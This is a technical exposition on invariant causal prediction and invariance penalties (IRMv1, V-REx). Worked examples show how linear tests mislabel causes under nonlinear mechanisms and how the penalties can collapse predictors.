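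Mey and Castro's version of ICP loosens the hypothesis by allowing a different line in each environment and requiring only that the residuals have the same distribution. They intended it for mechanisms that really do change, as when the quality of health care alters the effect of a risk factor, but it also helps here. Once the data are centred within each environment, the residuals around A's line and B's line have identical distributions, so $\{X_1\}$ passes and the empty set fails. The test can still reject the true cause, however, because the residuals also contain the curvature that the line misses. If the variance of $X_1$ in B were 1 instead of 0.5, the residual variance would be 1.0 in B against 0.625 in A, and the true cause would fail again.

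### Every set may fail

If the parents fail and so does every other set, ICP reports the empty set. This is formally correct because the empty set is contained in any set of true causes, but Peters and colleagues accept that the method then has no power to find the causes. They also add the condition that the test must have maximal power to reject false hypotheses. With limited data, the test may reject the parents but still lack the power to reject a wrong set.

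ICP reports no inputs when the test rejects every set, partly by convention. It intersects the accepted sets, and in ordinary set theory the intersection of no sets contains every element, which here would mean every input. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, therefore define the answer to be empty in this case. The choice also matters for newer methods. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for a rule that reports an input if no invariant set excludes it. If there are no invariant sets, a rule of this kind would report every input, so it needs a separate check that at least one set passes.

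### Proposition 5 and the limit to ancestors

The guarantee fails when the test rejects the set of parents and the sets that pass share a variable that isn't a parent. Peters and colleagues argue that this mistake is "not too severe" because, under certain assumptions, everything ICP reports in the limit of unlimited data is at least an *ancestor* of $Y$, meaning a direct or indirect cause (their Proposition 5).

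The proposition assumes a structural causal model over $Y$, the inputs and possibly some hidden variables. It adds to the causal graph a discrete variable $E$ that records the environment. Each environment has positive probability, and an arrow runs from $E$ to every variable on which some environment intervenes, whether by fixing its value or by a softer change such as more noise. The joint distribution of all these variables must be *faithful* to the graph. This means that every conditional independence in the distribution follows from the structure of the graph, and none arises because effects happen to cancel. Then

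$$\bigcap_{S:\ H_{0,S}\text{ is true}} S\ \subseteq\ \mathrm{AN}(Y),$$

where $\mathrm{AN}(Y)$ is the set of ancestors of $Y$ and $H_{0,S}$ is the general null hypothesis, that $Y$ given $X_S$ has the same distribution in every environment.

The proof starts from the fact that $H_{0,S}$ is true exactly when $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $X_S$. By faithfulness, the variables in $S$ must then block every path in the graph from $E$ to $Y$. If $S$ contains variables that are not ancestors of $Y$, at least one of them, $W$, has no directed path to any other member of $S$. Removing $W$ opens no path between $E$ and $Y$, so the smaller set is also invariant. Repeating this step leaves an invariant set made up only of ancestors, and the intersection of all invariant sets lies inside it. If an environment intervenes directly on $Y$, no set is invariant and ICP returns no variables.

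This result applies when the causal assumptions fail. In Peters and colleagues' illustration, a hidden cause of $Y$ is linked to an observed parent, $X_2$. The set $\{X_2\}$ fails the invariance test, while $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ pass, so ICP returns $X_1$, an ancestor that is not a parent. When only the function class is wrong, the parents still satisfy the general null hypothesis, so a valid test of that hypothesis would keep the original, stronger guarantee.

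The proposition does not cover a *linear* test applied to a nonlinear mechanism, because passing such a test is not equivalent to independence of $Y$ and $E$. The test can reject the parents when the independence holds, as in the quadratic example, and it can accept a set when the independence fails. Heinze-Deml and colleagues illustrate the second error with two environments in which $Y$ is $2X$ plus noise and the two noise distributions have the same mean and variance but different shapes. The step that removes $W$ also fails, since the smaller set may be invariant but no longer linearly related to $Y$. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct an example in which linear ICP accepts a set containing an effect of $Y$. Peters and colleagues say later in their paper that they have given arguments why nonlinearities lead to rejection of the whole model and not to false positives. The linear test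 can have that outcome, but Proposition 5 does not guarantee it.

### An ancestor in place of two parents

Another example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues shows linear ICP replacing the parents with an ancestor. The environment $E$ shifts $X_1$, which affects $Y$ only through $X_2$ and $X_3$:

$$X_1\leftarrow E+\eta_1,\qquad X_2\leftarrow\sqrt{3X_1+\eta_2},\qquad X_3\leftarrow\sqrt{2X_1+\eta_3},\qquad Y\leftarrow X_2^2-X_3^2+\eta_Y.$$

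The noise terms $\eta$ are independent with mean zero, and $X_1$ must be large enough for the roots to exist. The parents of $Y$ are $X_2$ and $X_3$. Squaring undoes the square roots, so substitution gives

$$Y=(3X_1+\eta_2)-(2X_1+\eta_3)+\eta_Y=X_1+(\eta_2-\eta_3+\eta_Y).$$

$Y$ equals a linear function of $X_1$ with slope 1, plus noise that is independent of $X_1$ and has the same distribution in every environment, but its dependence on its parents is nonlinear.

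To see how linear ICP behaves in this case, suppose that $E=3$ in one environment and $E=12$ in the other, and that $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$ have the same small variance. The table gives the approximate best-fit coefficients for every set of inputs.

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficients at $E=3$ | Coefficients at $E=12$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean of $Y$) | 3 | 12 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
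| $X_2$ | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| $X_3$ | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | −2, 6 | −2, 12 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 3, −4.9 | 3, −9.8 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | 6, −4.9 | 12, −9.8 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0, 6, −4.9 | 0, 12, −9.8 |

Only $\{X_1\}$ has the same coefficients in both environments. With enough data, a test that compares coefficients rejects every other set, and it accepts $\{X_1\}$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, ICP would wrongly report a variable as a parent at least about 95% of the time, although its guarantee was supposed to limit this error to 5%.

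The theorem still holds. Peters and colleagues prove coverage for any set that satisfies their linear invariance assumption, which they deliberately state without the word "causality". The set $\{X_1\}$ satisfies this assumption, but it is wrong to go further and identify it with the parents of $Y$.

$Y$ given $X_1$ has the same distribution in both environments, and so does $Y$ given $X_2$ and $X_3$. A valid test of the general null hypothesis would therefore usually accept both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2, X_3\}$. These sets have no variable in common, so ICP would report no causes. (Patel's two conditions can't both hold here, because $\{X_1\}$ is invariant but contains neither parent.) In this example, ICP gives a wrong answer instead of an uninformative one because the test uses the wrong function class.

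Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest that the failure may be considered mild, since $X_1$ is at least an ancestor of $Y$. Raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit on average, provided $X_2$ and $X_3$ are free to respond. But suppose a policy holds $X_2$ fixed at $c$. Then $Y=c^2-2X_1-\eta_3+\eta_Y$, and the slope on $X_1$ changes from 1 to −2. An analyst who believed $X_1$ was the only direct cause would expect holding $X_2$ fixed to make no difference. How bad the mistake is depends on which variables someone later changes.

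### What an empty answer is worth

Invariance tests can find no causes for three reasons. The empty set may pass, because the environments are too similar or there is too little data. Several sets may pass with no variable common to all of them. Or every set may fail. The report "no causes found" is the same in all three cases, and it never means that the inputs have no effect on $Y$.

The software does separate the last possibility from the others. The R package lists the accepted sets and has an output called "modelReject", which is true if even the best-fitting set has too low a p-value. Meinshausen describes the check as protection against making statements when the model is obviously unsuitable. The check doesn't identify which assumption is wrong, because a curved mechanism, a hidden cause and an intervention on $Y$ can each make every set fail.

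If several sets pass but no variable belongs to all of them, the analyst can still learn something about the causes. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for causes of national fertility rates, using continents as environments and nonlinear tests. Three sets passed, and no variable was in all three. One contained mortality under the age of five, and the other two contained infant mortality, which is highly correlated with it. They therefore reported *defining sets*, the smallest sets that share at least one variable with every accepted set. One defining set consisted of the two mortality rates, so they concluded that at least one of the two is a parent. This inference again requires the true set to be among those accepted, so it would be wrong to draw it from a linear test that had rejected the parents.

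Giving no answer when every set fails is most useful when the analyst has many questions and can leave some unanswered. Peters and colleagues applied linear ICP to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using data from 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that were each missing one gene. They expected nonlinear relations and hidden causes, so they made no prediction for a gene unless at least one set reached a p-value of 0.1. Method II then gave eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check against deletion experiments, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.01, Method II gave 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

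This is consistent with the idea that dropping badly fitting models removes errors, although the counts are small and Method I did no worse with the lower cutoff (three of four pairs correct before, six of seven after). The experiment also couldn't reveal mistakes like the one in the square-root example, because it counted indirect causes as successes. A pair was correct if deleting the first gene moved the second gene's activity into the extreme 1% at either end of its normal range. A goodness-of-fit cutoff wouldn't prevent such mistakes either, because the model that uses only $X_1$ in that example fits the data well.

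## When does a spurious feature look more stable than the cause?

Linear ICP can report an effect of $Y$ as a cause of $Y$, which is a worse mistake than finding nothing or naming an indirect cause. This can happen when the effect carries information about curvature that a linear fit on the cause misses. The regression then gives the effect weight to make up for the missing curvature, and the resulting equation may vary less between environments than a linear fit on the cause alone.

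### A stand-in for the missing curve

*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong et al., 2020) studies the simplest form of this substitution. It divides the inputs into stable features, which affect $Y$ in the same way everywhere, and unstable features, which have no effect on $Y$ but may correlate with the stable ones. Given the stable features, the unstable ones add no information about $Y$, so a correctly specified regression gives them zero weight in large samples. A linear regression that omits a nonlinear term generally still gives them some weight.

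Take one cause $X_1$ and one unstable feature $V$. Let $r(X_1)$ be the remainder that a line in $X_1$ misses, and let $\tilde V_e$ be what is left of $V$ after subtracting its best linear prediction from $X_1$ in environment $e$. The weight on $V$ in that environment is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_e(\tilde V_e,\,r(X_1))}{\mathrm{Var}_e(\tilde V_e)},$$

which differs from zero whenever $V$ follows the curve to some extent. In the quadratic example, suppose that $V=X_1^2+M$, where $M$ is independent noise with variance 1. The best weight on $V$ is then $1/6$ in both environments, although $V$ does not affect $Y$ and $Y$ does not affect $V$. Adding $V$ also makes the regression look more stable. The excess risk of a common line is 0.5 with $X_1$ alone and at most 0.22 with $V$ included. Without the noise $M$, the weight would be 0.5 and the excess risk would be zero, because $V$ would supply exactly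 the missing term.

Kuang and colleagues simulated such a case with ten inputs, five of them stable. The true function contained a product of three stable features that the linear regression left out. They correlated one unstable feature with this function by preferentially keeping observations in which the two had similar values. With 2,000 observations, least squares gave the unstable features weights that added up to about 0.33 in absolute value, where the correct total was zero. Lasso and ridge regression, which penalise large coefficients, did no better. These regressions predicted better than a method that suppressed the unstable weights when the test data had a similar correlation, but much worse once the correlation changed sign.

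An unobserved cause can have the same effect as a missing nonlinear term. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example in which $Y=C_1+C_2+\varepsilon_Y$. The analyst observes only $C_2$ and a proxy $X=C_1-C_2+\varepsilon_X$, where $C_1$, $C_2$, $\varepsilon_Y$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor from $C_2$ alone has risk 2, while the best predictor from $C_2$ and $X$ is $1.5\,C_2+0.5\,X$, with risk 1.5. If the mean of $C_1$ then shifts by $\delta$, the risk of the first predictor rises by $\delta^2$ and that of the second by only $\delta^2/4$, so the predictor that uses the non-causal proxy is also more stable. If the measurement of $X$ becomes noisier instead, the first predictor is unaffected and the second eventually does worse than the first.

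In the quadratic example, $X_1^2$ plays the role of $C_1$. But $X_1^2$ is a function of an input the analyst already has, so a larger predictor class can include it, whereas a hidden cause would require new measurements.

### An effect of $Y$ that straightens the relation

Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct a case in which the substitution is perfect. Their numerical version keeps $Y=X_1+0.5\,X_1^2+N$ and adds an input that depends on both $X_1$ and $Y$:

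$$X_2=0.5\,X_1^2-X_1+Y+N_2.$$

The noise terms $N$ and $N_2$ are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Only the distribution of $X_1$ differs between A and B.

Substituting the equation for $Y$ gives $X_2=X_1^2+N+N_2$. Someone who knows $X_1$ and $X_2$ can therefore compute $X_2-X_1^2$, which is the sum of the two noise terms. Since they have the same variance, the best guess for $N$ is half of that sum. Hence

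$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=X_1+0.5\,X_1^2+0.5\,(X_2-X_1^2)=X_1+0.5\,X_2.$$

The quadratic terms cancel, leaving an error of $0.5\,(N-N_2)$, which has variance 0.25 and is independent of both inputs. This derivation doesn't depend on the distribution of $X_1$, so the same linear equation is optimal in A, B and any other environment where only that distribution changes. Its risk is 0.25, half that of the true causal function, because $X_2$ also provides information about the noise in $Y$.

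The table gives the best linear predictor for each set of inputs, with its risk in parentheses.

| Inputs | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25$ (1.125) | $4.25$ (5.125) |
| $X_1$ | $0.25+X_1$ (0.625) | $-1.75+3X_1$ (0.625) |
| $X_2$ | $0.5X_2$ (0.75) | $1.05+0.71X_2$ (0.33) |
| $X_1,X_2$ | $X_1+0.5X_2$ (0.25) | $X_1+0.5X_2$ (0.25) |

With enough data, a test that compares coefficients rejects the first three sets and accepts $\{X_1,X_2\}$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. As the only accepted set, it is also the intersection, so linear ICP reports $X_2$ as a cause of $Y$. (The default residual test in the R package would still let $\{X_1\}$ pass by luck if A and B supplied equally many observations, and ICP would then return $X_1$.)

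An analyst who trusted the report would expect a one-unit increase in $X_2$ to raise $Y$ by 0.5, but it would leave $Y$ unchanged. This error is more serious than the one in the square-root example, where the reported variable was an indirect cause of $Y$, so changing it did change $Y$.

Prediction suffers too if the mechanism of $X_2$ changes later. Suppose a new environment adds a constant $c$ to $X_2$. The predictor $X_1+0.5X_2$ is then off by $0.5c$ on average, and its risk is

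$$0.25+0.25\,c^2.$$

The predictor with $X_2$ does worse than the true causal function once $|c|$ exceeds 1. At $c=3$ its risk is 2.5, five times that of the causal function. However, an analyst limited to straight lines can't use the causal function. In an environment where $X_1$ is distributed as in A or B, the pooled line in $X_1$ has risk 1.125, and the predictor with $X_2$ has lower risk until $|c|$ reaches about 1.87.

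Zuo and Wang propose using the inputs from a new environment, which are available before any outcomes, to judge whether a proxy is still reliable. In this example, the quantity to check is the average of $X_2-X_1^2$, which is 0 in A and B but $c$ after the shift. The variance of $X_2$ and its correlation with $X_1$ would not reveal the change, because adding a constant affects neither. The mean of $X_2$ alone would be ambiguous, because it also changes when $X_1$ shifts.

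### An invariant set that contains an effect

The linear test correctly accepts $\{X_1,X_2\}$. The mechanism of $X_2$ is the same in A and B, so the distribution of $Y$ given both inputs is also the same. A perfect test of the general null hypothesis would accept both this set and $\{X_1\}$, and their intersection would exclude $X_2$. The mistake arises only because the linear test wrongly rejects $\{X_1\}$.

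Allowing quadratic terms corrects the mistake. The model $X_1+0.5\,X_1^2$ then fits both environments, $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ both pass, and ICP returns $X_1$. The conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_2$ alone still differs between A and B, so with enough data a suitable test rejects $\{X_2\}$.

The data from A and B cannot show by themselves that $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. Consider a different system in which $X_2$ is a cause:

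$$X_2=X_1^2+U,\qquad Y=X_1+0.5\,X_2+W,$$

where $U$ and $W$ are independent normal noise terms with variances 1 and 0.25. For every value of $X_1$, this system gives $X_2$ and $Y$ the same means, variances and covariance as the original. The two systems therefore produce identical data in every environment that changes only $X_1$. In the second system, linear ICP's answer of $\{X_1,X_2\}$ would be exactly right. The answer $\{X_1\}$ is safe in both, because $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ either way. An experiment that changed $X_2$ directly would distinguish them.

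*Causal inference in partially linear structural equation models* (Rothenhäusler, Ernest and Bühlmann, 2016) develops the general theory of pairs of causal models that produce the same data. Heinze-Deml and colleagues name this theory as the motivation for their example. It covers models in which every variable is a sum of functions of its direct causes plus normal noise, and includes cases where a relation is linear in one model and nonlinear in the other. In their example, the direct effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ is curved if $Y$ causes $X_2$ and straight if $X_2$ causes $Y$. Choosing the model with linear equations therefore gives the wrong causal direction, that $X_2$ causes $Y$.

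### When the effect's own mechanism shifts

The relation between $Y$ and its effects may also change across training environments. Invariance methods are supposed to detect such changes and discard the spurious feature. Suppose B now adds 1 to $X_2$ and everything else stays the same. The conditional mean of $Y$ given both inputs is still $X_1+0.5X_2$ in A, but it is $X_1+0.5X_2-0.5$ in B, so $\{X_1\}$ is now the only invariant set.

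With linear predictors, the comparison still favours the spurious feature. The common predictor $X_1+0.5X_2-0.25$ has an intercept halfway between those of the two environments. It is off by 0.25 in each, so its excess risk is 0.0625 in both. The best common linear predictor has an average excess risk of about 0.02. With $X_1$ alone, the excess risk of the pooled line is 0.5, as before. An analyst who ranked sets of inputs by how well one equation fits both environments would prefer $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, even though their relation to $Y$ really changed. Training penalties that reward this kind of agreement are based on the same ranking.

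The next table gives the average excess risk of the best common predictor, with and without the term $X_1^2$.

| Predictor class | $X_1$ alone | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in the inputs | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus $X_1^2$ | 0 | 0.019 |

Adding the quadratic term reduces the first column to zero, which restores the right order. The second column hardly changes, because the shift in $X_2$ is real and no term in $X_1$ fully accounts for it. But even with the quadratic term, the common predictor that includes $X_2$ is still more accurate than the causal function. Its average risk in A and B is about 0.27, against 0.5 for the causal function, so someone who chose inputs by training error alone would still keep $X_2$.

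The linear class would rank the two sets correctly only if the shift in $X_2$ were very large. The average excess risk with both inputs reaches 0.5 only when B adds about 7.5 to $X_2$, while the standard deviation of $X_2$ is 1.2 in A and 3.1 in B.

With unlimited data, a linear test of invariance would reject both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$. The amount of data it needs to reject each set depends on the size of the mismatch relative to the noise, which is $0.5/0.625=0.8$ for the cause alone and about $0.02/0.25=0.08$ for both inputs. A test that compares coefficients therefore needs roughly ten times as many observations to reject the pair as to reject the cause. At sample sizes in between, it can reject the true cause and accept the pair, which includes an effect of $Y$ whose mechanism has changed.

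### Is the example too finely tuned?

Heinze-Deml and colleagues say themselves that the functions in their example have to be "fine-tuned". In its general form, the causal function is $f(x)=\alpha x+\beta h(x)$ for some curve $h$, and $X_2$ equals $h(X_1)-\gamma f(X_1)+\gamma Y+N_2$. Substituting for $Y$ leaves $X_2=h(X_1)+\gamma N+N_2$. The same reasoning as before gives

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\alpha X_1+(\beta-\kappa)\,h(X_1)+\kappa X_2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(N)}{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N)+\mathrm{Var}(N_2)}.$$

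The curve disappears only if $\kappa=\beta$, which requires two conditions to hold together. First, once the equation for $Y$ is substituted, $X_2$ must depend on $X_1$ through a curve of the same shape as the one for $Y$, apart from linear terms. Second, the weight $X_2$ should get as a predictor of the noise in $Y$ must equal the weight at which it replaces the curve. In the numerical example both weights are 0.5. If both curves are quadratic, the first condition holds automatically, and only the weights still have to match.

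Rothenhäusler and colleagues discuss a related case in which two nonlinear effects of the same variable cancel, and call it "arguably a degenerate scenario". The set of possible curves is so large that two mechanisms would rarely have proportional curvature by chance. Faithfulness does not exclude such cases, because it only rules out extra conditional independences, and the cancellation creates none. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead propose assuming that the second derivatives of a variable's nonlinear effects on its children are linearly independent functions. The example violates this assumption because $X_1$ affects both $Y$ and $X_2$ through $0.5\,X_1^2$, so the two second derivatives are equal.

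This objection is correct about the exact result. If $\kappa$ differs even slightly from $\beta$, a linear test with unlimited data also rejects $\{X_1,X_2\}$, and linear ICP reports no causes. But the reversed ranking doesn't depend on exact equality. If the variance of $N_2$ is 1 instead of 0.5, the best coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0.375 in environment A, and 1.5 and 0.375 in environment B. The slope on $X_1$ differs by 0.5 between the environments, compared with 2 when $X_1$ is the only input. The best common predictor with both inputs has an excess risk of about 0.016, compared with 0.5 for the cause alone.

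The reversal occurs even when $X_2$ is just a noisy copy of the target, $X_2=Y+N_2$, with the original noise variance of 0.5. The best weight on $X_2$ is 0.56 in both environments, while the slope on $X_1$ is 0.44 in A and 1.33 in B. The best common predictor has an excess risk of about 0.07, roughly a seventh of that for $X_1$ alone. The copy of $Y$ contains the whole causal function, including its curvature, so a regression that also uses the copy has less curvature left to approximate with a line in $X_1$.

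Fine-tuning thus mainly affects how large the sample must be before the false result disappears. A test that compares coefficients needs roughly 18 times as much data to reject $\{X_1,X_2\}$ as to reject $\{X_1\}$ with the doubled noise variance, and roughly three times as much with the noisy copy. The exact example is the limiting case, where no amount of data is enough. A false report of $X_2$ also requires the test to reject $\{X_1\}$ and every other set that lacks $X_2$, so too small a sample would usually produce no report at all.

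### Why the ancestor guarantee does not help

$X_2$ is a descendant of $Y$, even though Proposition 5 of Peters and colleagues limits mistakes to ancestors of $Y$. The proposition covers sets that satisfy the general null hypothesis, but the linear test rejects one of those sets, $\{X_1\}$.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) gives a later version of the guarantee that states the requirements on the test more explicitly. It calls a set minimally invariant if the set is invariant and none of its proper subsets is. Under faithfulness, and with no hidden variables, every member of such a set is an ancestor of $Y$. The method therefore reports the union of all minimally invariant sets, which contains everything that ICP would report and often more. For the method to work on data, the theorem requires a test that controls its error rate for every minimally invariant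 set and, as the sample grows, rejects every set that does not contain one.

In the example, $\{X_1\}$ is the only minimally invariant set, but a linear test that compares coefficients rejects it with probability approaching 1, so the first requirement fails. The test also rejects the empty set and $\{X_2\}$, so $\{X_1,X_2\}$ appears to have no invariant proper subset. The procedure would then classify $\{X_1,X_2\}$ as minimally invariant and report $X_2$ as an ancestor of $Y$. With a test that allows for the quadratic term, the procedure would find $\{X_1\}$ and report only the cause.

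## What do invariance penalties do to the causal predictor?

Invariance tests accept or reject each set of inputs. IRMv1 and V-REx instead train one predictor on all the environments and add a penalty to the training loss when its fit differs across them. In the quadratic example, if only straight lines in $X_1$ are allowed, the two methods produce very different predictors, and neither is the causal function.

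### Two penalties on the same line

IRMv1 penalises the square of the gradient $2\,\mathbb E_e[f(f-Y)]$ in each environment. For the pooled line $f=0.25+2X_1$, the errors $f-Y$ average to zero in both A and B, so the expectation is the covariance between prediction and error. The best slope in A is 1, so the pooled line is too steep by 1 and the covariance is $2\cdot 1\cdot 0.5=1$. The best slope in B is 3, so the line is too shallow by 1 and the covariance is $2\cdot(-1)\cdot 0.5=-1$. The gradients are $+2$ and $-2$, and the total penalty is 8. The loss in A would be lowest if every prediction were multiplied by 0.52, and the loss in B would be lowest with a factor of 1.05.

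V-REx compares only the average losses. The pooled line has a risk of 1.125 in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled line, $0.25+2X_1$ | 1.125 | 1.125 | 8 | 0 |
| Zero for every input | 1.19 | 23.19 | 0 | 121 |
| True curve, $X_1+0.5X_1^2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1+0.5X_2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

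The zero predictor passes IRMv1 because multiplying zero by any factor changes nothing. The true curve passes both penalties, but it isn't a straight line. The last predictor uses the effect $X_2$ in place of the missing curve and also passes both penalties. It has the lowest squared error of any function of the two inputs, so ordinary training would produce it, as would training with IRMv1 or V-REx at every penalty weight.

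### What survives a hard IRMv1 constraint

Suppose that the analyst has only $X_1$ and insists on a gradient of exactly zero in both environments. A line $a+bX_1$ must then satisfy

$$a^2-0.25a+0.5b^2-0.5b=0\quad\text{(A)},$$
$$s^2-4.25s+0.5b^2-1.5b=0\quad\text{(B)},\qquad s=a+2b.$$

Here $s$ is the line's average prediction in B. The lines that satisfy the first condition form an ellipse, and none of them has $s$ above 2.25. For these lines, the second condition requires $s$ to be either above 4.2 or close to zero, so $s$ must be close to zero. The solutions are the zero predictor and, approximately, $0.035-0.015X_1$. The second has an average risk of 12.2, compared with 1.125 for the pooled line, and its slope has the wrong sign. Adding a third environment C, in which $X_1$ has mean 1 and the same variance, rules out this line too.

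This collapse can happen even when the curve is slight. If $Y=X_1+0.05X_1^2+N$, the pooled line has a risk of 0.506 in each environment, of which 0.5 is noise. The hard constraint still excludes this line and admits only the zero predictor and a line near $-0.18+0.08X_1$.

Sampling error can have the same effect. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, considered a binary target and two binary inputs. The first input agreed with the target 75% of the time in each of three environments, and the second agreed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The hard constraint selected a predictor that used only the first input. When they changed the percentages slightly to imitate finite samples (75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% for the first input), the constraint selected the zero predictor.

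### Intermediate penalty weights

In practice, IRMv1 adds the penalty with a finite weight $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the best line in $X_1$ hardly changes at first. It is $0.25+2X_1$ without a penalty, about $0.36+2.03X_1$ at $\lambda=0.1$, and about $0.45+1.99X_1$ at $\lambda=1$. Every line near these has a penalty of at least about 4.8. At a weight of roughly 4.6, the weighted penalty exceeds the extra error from giving up prediction, and the best solution jumps to almost zero. With the weaker curve, the jump comes at a weight of about 700. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* uses weights between 10,000 and 100,000 for its image experiments, although weights for different data and losses aren't directly comparable.

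Training may not make the jump in practice. A local minimum remains near $0.48+1.98X_1$ however large the weight is, so an optimiser that starts from the pooled line can stay there. One that starts near zero can also stay near zero. Kamath and colleagues note that the IRMv1 objective need not be convex, even for squared loss, and that standard optimisers sometimes stop at local minima.

The timing of the penalty matters for the same reason. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues report that both penalties push a network towards a constant prediction if they act before it has learned anything useful. They got their best results by raising the penalty weight after about 100 passes through the data. If they waited until the network had begun to memorise its training examples, the losses and gradients became too small for either penalty to guide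 it. A predictor that is useful after IRMv1 training therefore may not satisfy the constraint.

### Equal losses can be a coincidence

The pooled line has a V-REx penalty of zero only because A and B lie symmetrically around the region where it fits best. In C, which lies between them, the same line has a risk of 0.875, so including C makes the penalty nonzero.

Adding C to the training data changes the pooled line to $0.083+2X_1$, with risks of 1.15 in A and B and 0.74 in C. For lines of slope 2, the risk in A and B exceeds the risk in C by $0.5-a$, where $a$ is the intercept, so V-REx can remove the difference by raising the intercept. With a very large penalty weight, it gives the line $0.5+2X_1$, whose risk is 1.19 in all three environments, higher than the pooled line's risk in each.

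With enough environments even this way out disappears. If $X_1$ has mean $m$ and variance 0.5, the risk of a line $a+bX_1$ is

$$0.625+0.5\,(b-1-m)^2+\big(a-0.25+(b-1)m-0.5m^2\big)^2.$$

This is a fourth-degree polynomial in $m$, so it can take the same value for at most four values of $m$. No line can therefore have equal risks across five environments with different means. Krueger and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that equal risks identify the causal coefficients in a linear system. There, a wrong coefficient leads to a quadratic equation with at most two solutions, so three different interventions on each input are enough to rule it out. The true coefficients give equal risks in the linear system, but no straight line does so across the five environments when the mechanism is quadratic.

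Their more general theorem covers nonlinear mechanisms, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs and assumes the predictor can be any function. It therefore doesn't apply to an analyst who can only fit straight lines.

### Underfitting and noise look the same to V-REx

Making a predictor worse where it did well is sometimes the purpose of V-REx. Krueger and colleagues motivate it with a model that has too little capacity. The inputs are of two types, "costly" with probability $q$ and "cheap" otherwise, and the model has to name the type. Naming it correctly costs nothing. Calling a cheap input costly costs 2, and calling a costly one cheap costs 4. The model can't tell inputs apart, so it can choose only one number, the probability $p$ of answering "cheap". (The text defines $p$ as the probability of "costly", but the printed formula requires this reading.)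 Its expected loss is

$$2(1-p)(1-q)+4pq.$$

Ordinary training produces a predictor that always answers "costly" if the average $q$ is above $1/3$ and always answers "cheap" if it is below. A change in the mix of inputs can therefore reverse the best predictor in this small class, even though the right answer for each input stays the same. The losses are equal across mixes only if $p=1/3$, which gives a loss of $4/3$.

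Whether that is an improvement depends on the environments where the predictor is later used. If $q$ is 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, always answering "cheap" gives losses of 0.4 and 0.8, so V-REx more than triples the loss in the first environment, but it rules out a loss of 4 in an environment where every input is costly. This protects against the worst case but doesn't identify which features are causal. A model able to read the input would have zero loss in every environment and wouldn't need the protection.

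The drawback, which the paper concedes, is that V-REx doesn't distinguish underfitting from noise inherent in the data. Both raise the loss, but only underfitting can be reduced by a better fit. Krueger and colleagues work through the linear system

$$Y=w_1X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=w_2Y+N_2$$

with a predictor $c_1X_1+c_2X_2$. Its error contains the noise $N_Y$ multiplied by $c_2w_2-1$. If only the variance of $N_Y$ differs between environments, the losses are equal only when that factor is zero, so $c_2=1/w_2$. The lowest loss then has $c_1=0$. V-REx thus discards the cause and predicts from the effect alone, even though the linear class contains the correct function. If only the variance of $N_2$ differs, the same calculation gives $c_2=0$ and returns the causal predictor.

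Their simulations support this. When the noise in the target varied, the mean squared error of the estimated weights on the non-causal inputs reached 19.2 in one setting, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's variance of $Y$ from its loss didn't solve the problem.

### Why IRM is said to be harmless under covariate shift

The collapse of IRMv1 on straight lines seems to contradict two published claims. The first is by Krueger and colleagues, who write that when only the distribution of the inputs changes, "any predictor is an invariant predictor", and conclude that methods which promote only invariance, such as IRM, should not improve on ordinary training.

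Krueger and colleagues reason that $Y$ given all the inputs already has the same distribution everywhere, so there is nothing for IRM to remove. This is true of the data, but a fitted predictor can still have a nonzero penalty, as the pooled line does with its penalty of 8. If the model class contains the true conditional mean, ordinary training finds it in large samples and the penalty on it vanishes. Otherwise, IRM can do harm. In the same passage, they discuss low-capacity models as a reason to want robustness to covariate shift, but they don't consider what the IRM penalty does to such models.

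Ahuja and colleagues make the second claim, and state the condition openly. Their Proposition 4 assumes that the conditional mean $m(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$ is the same in every environment, that all environments cover the same range of inputs, that losses and gradients are bounded, and that $m$ belongs to a finite class $\mathcal H$ of candidate predictors. Ordinary training then comes within $\nu$ of the lowest risk, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the sample exceeds

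$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ bounds the loss. For IRM the 2 inside the logarithm becomes a 4, and the sample must also exceed a second threshold that doesn't depend on the size of $\mathcal H$. For large classes the two requirements are almost the same, hence their conclusion that neither method is clearly better.

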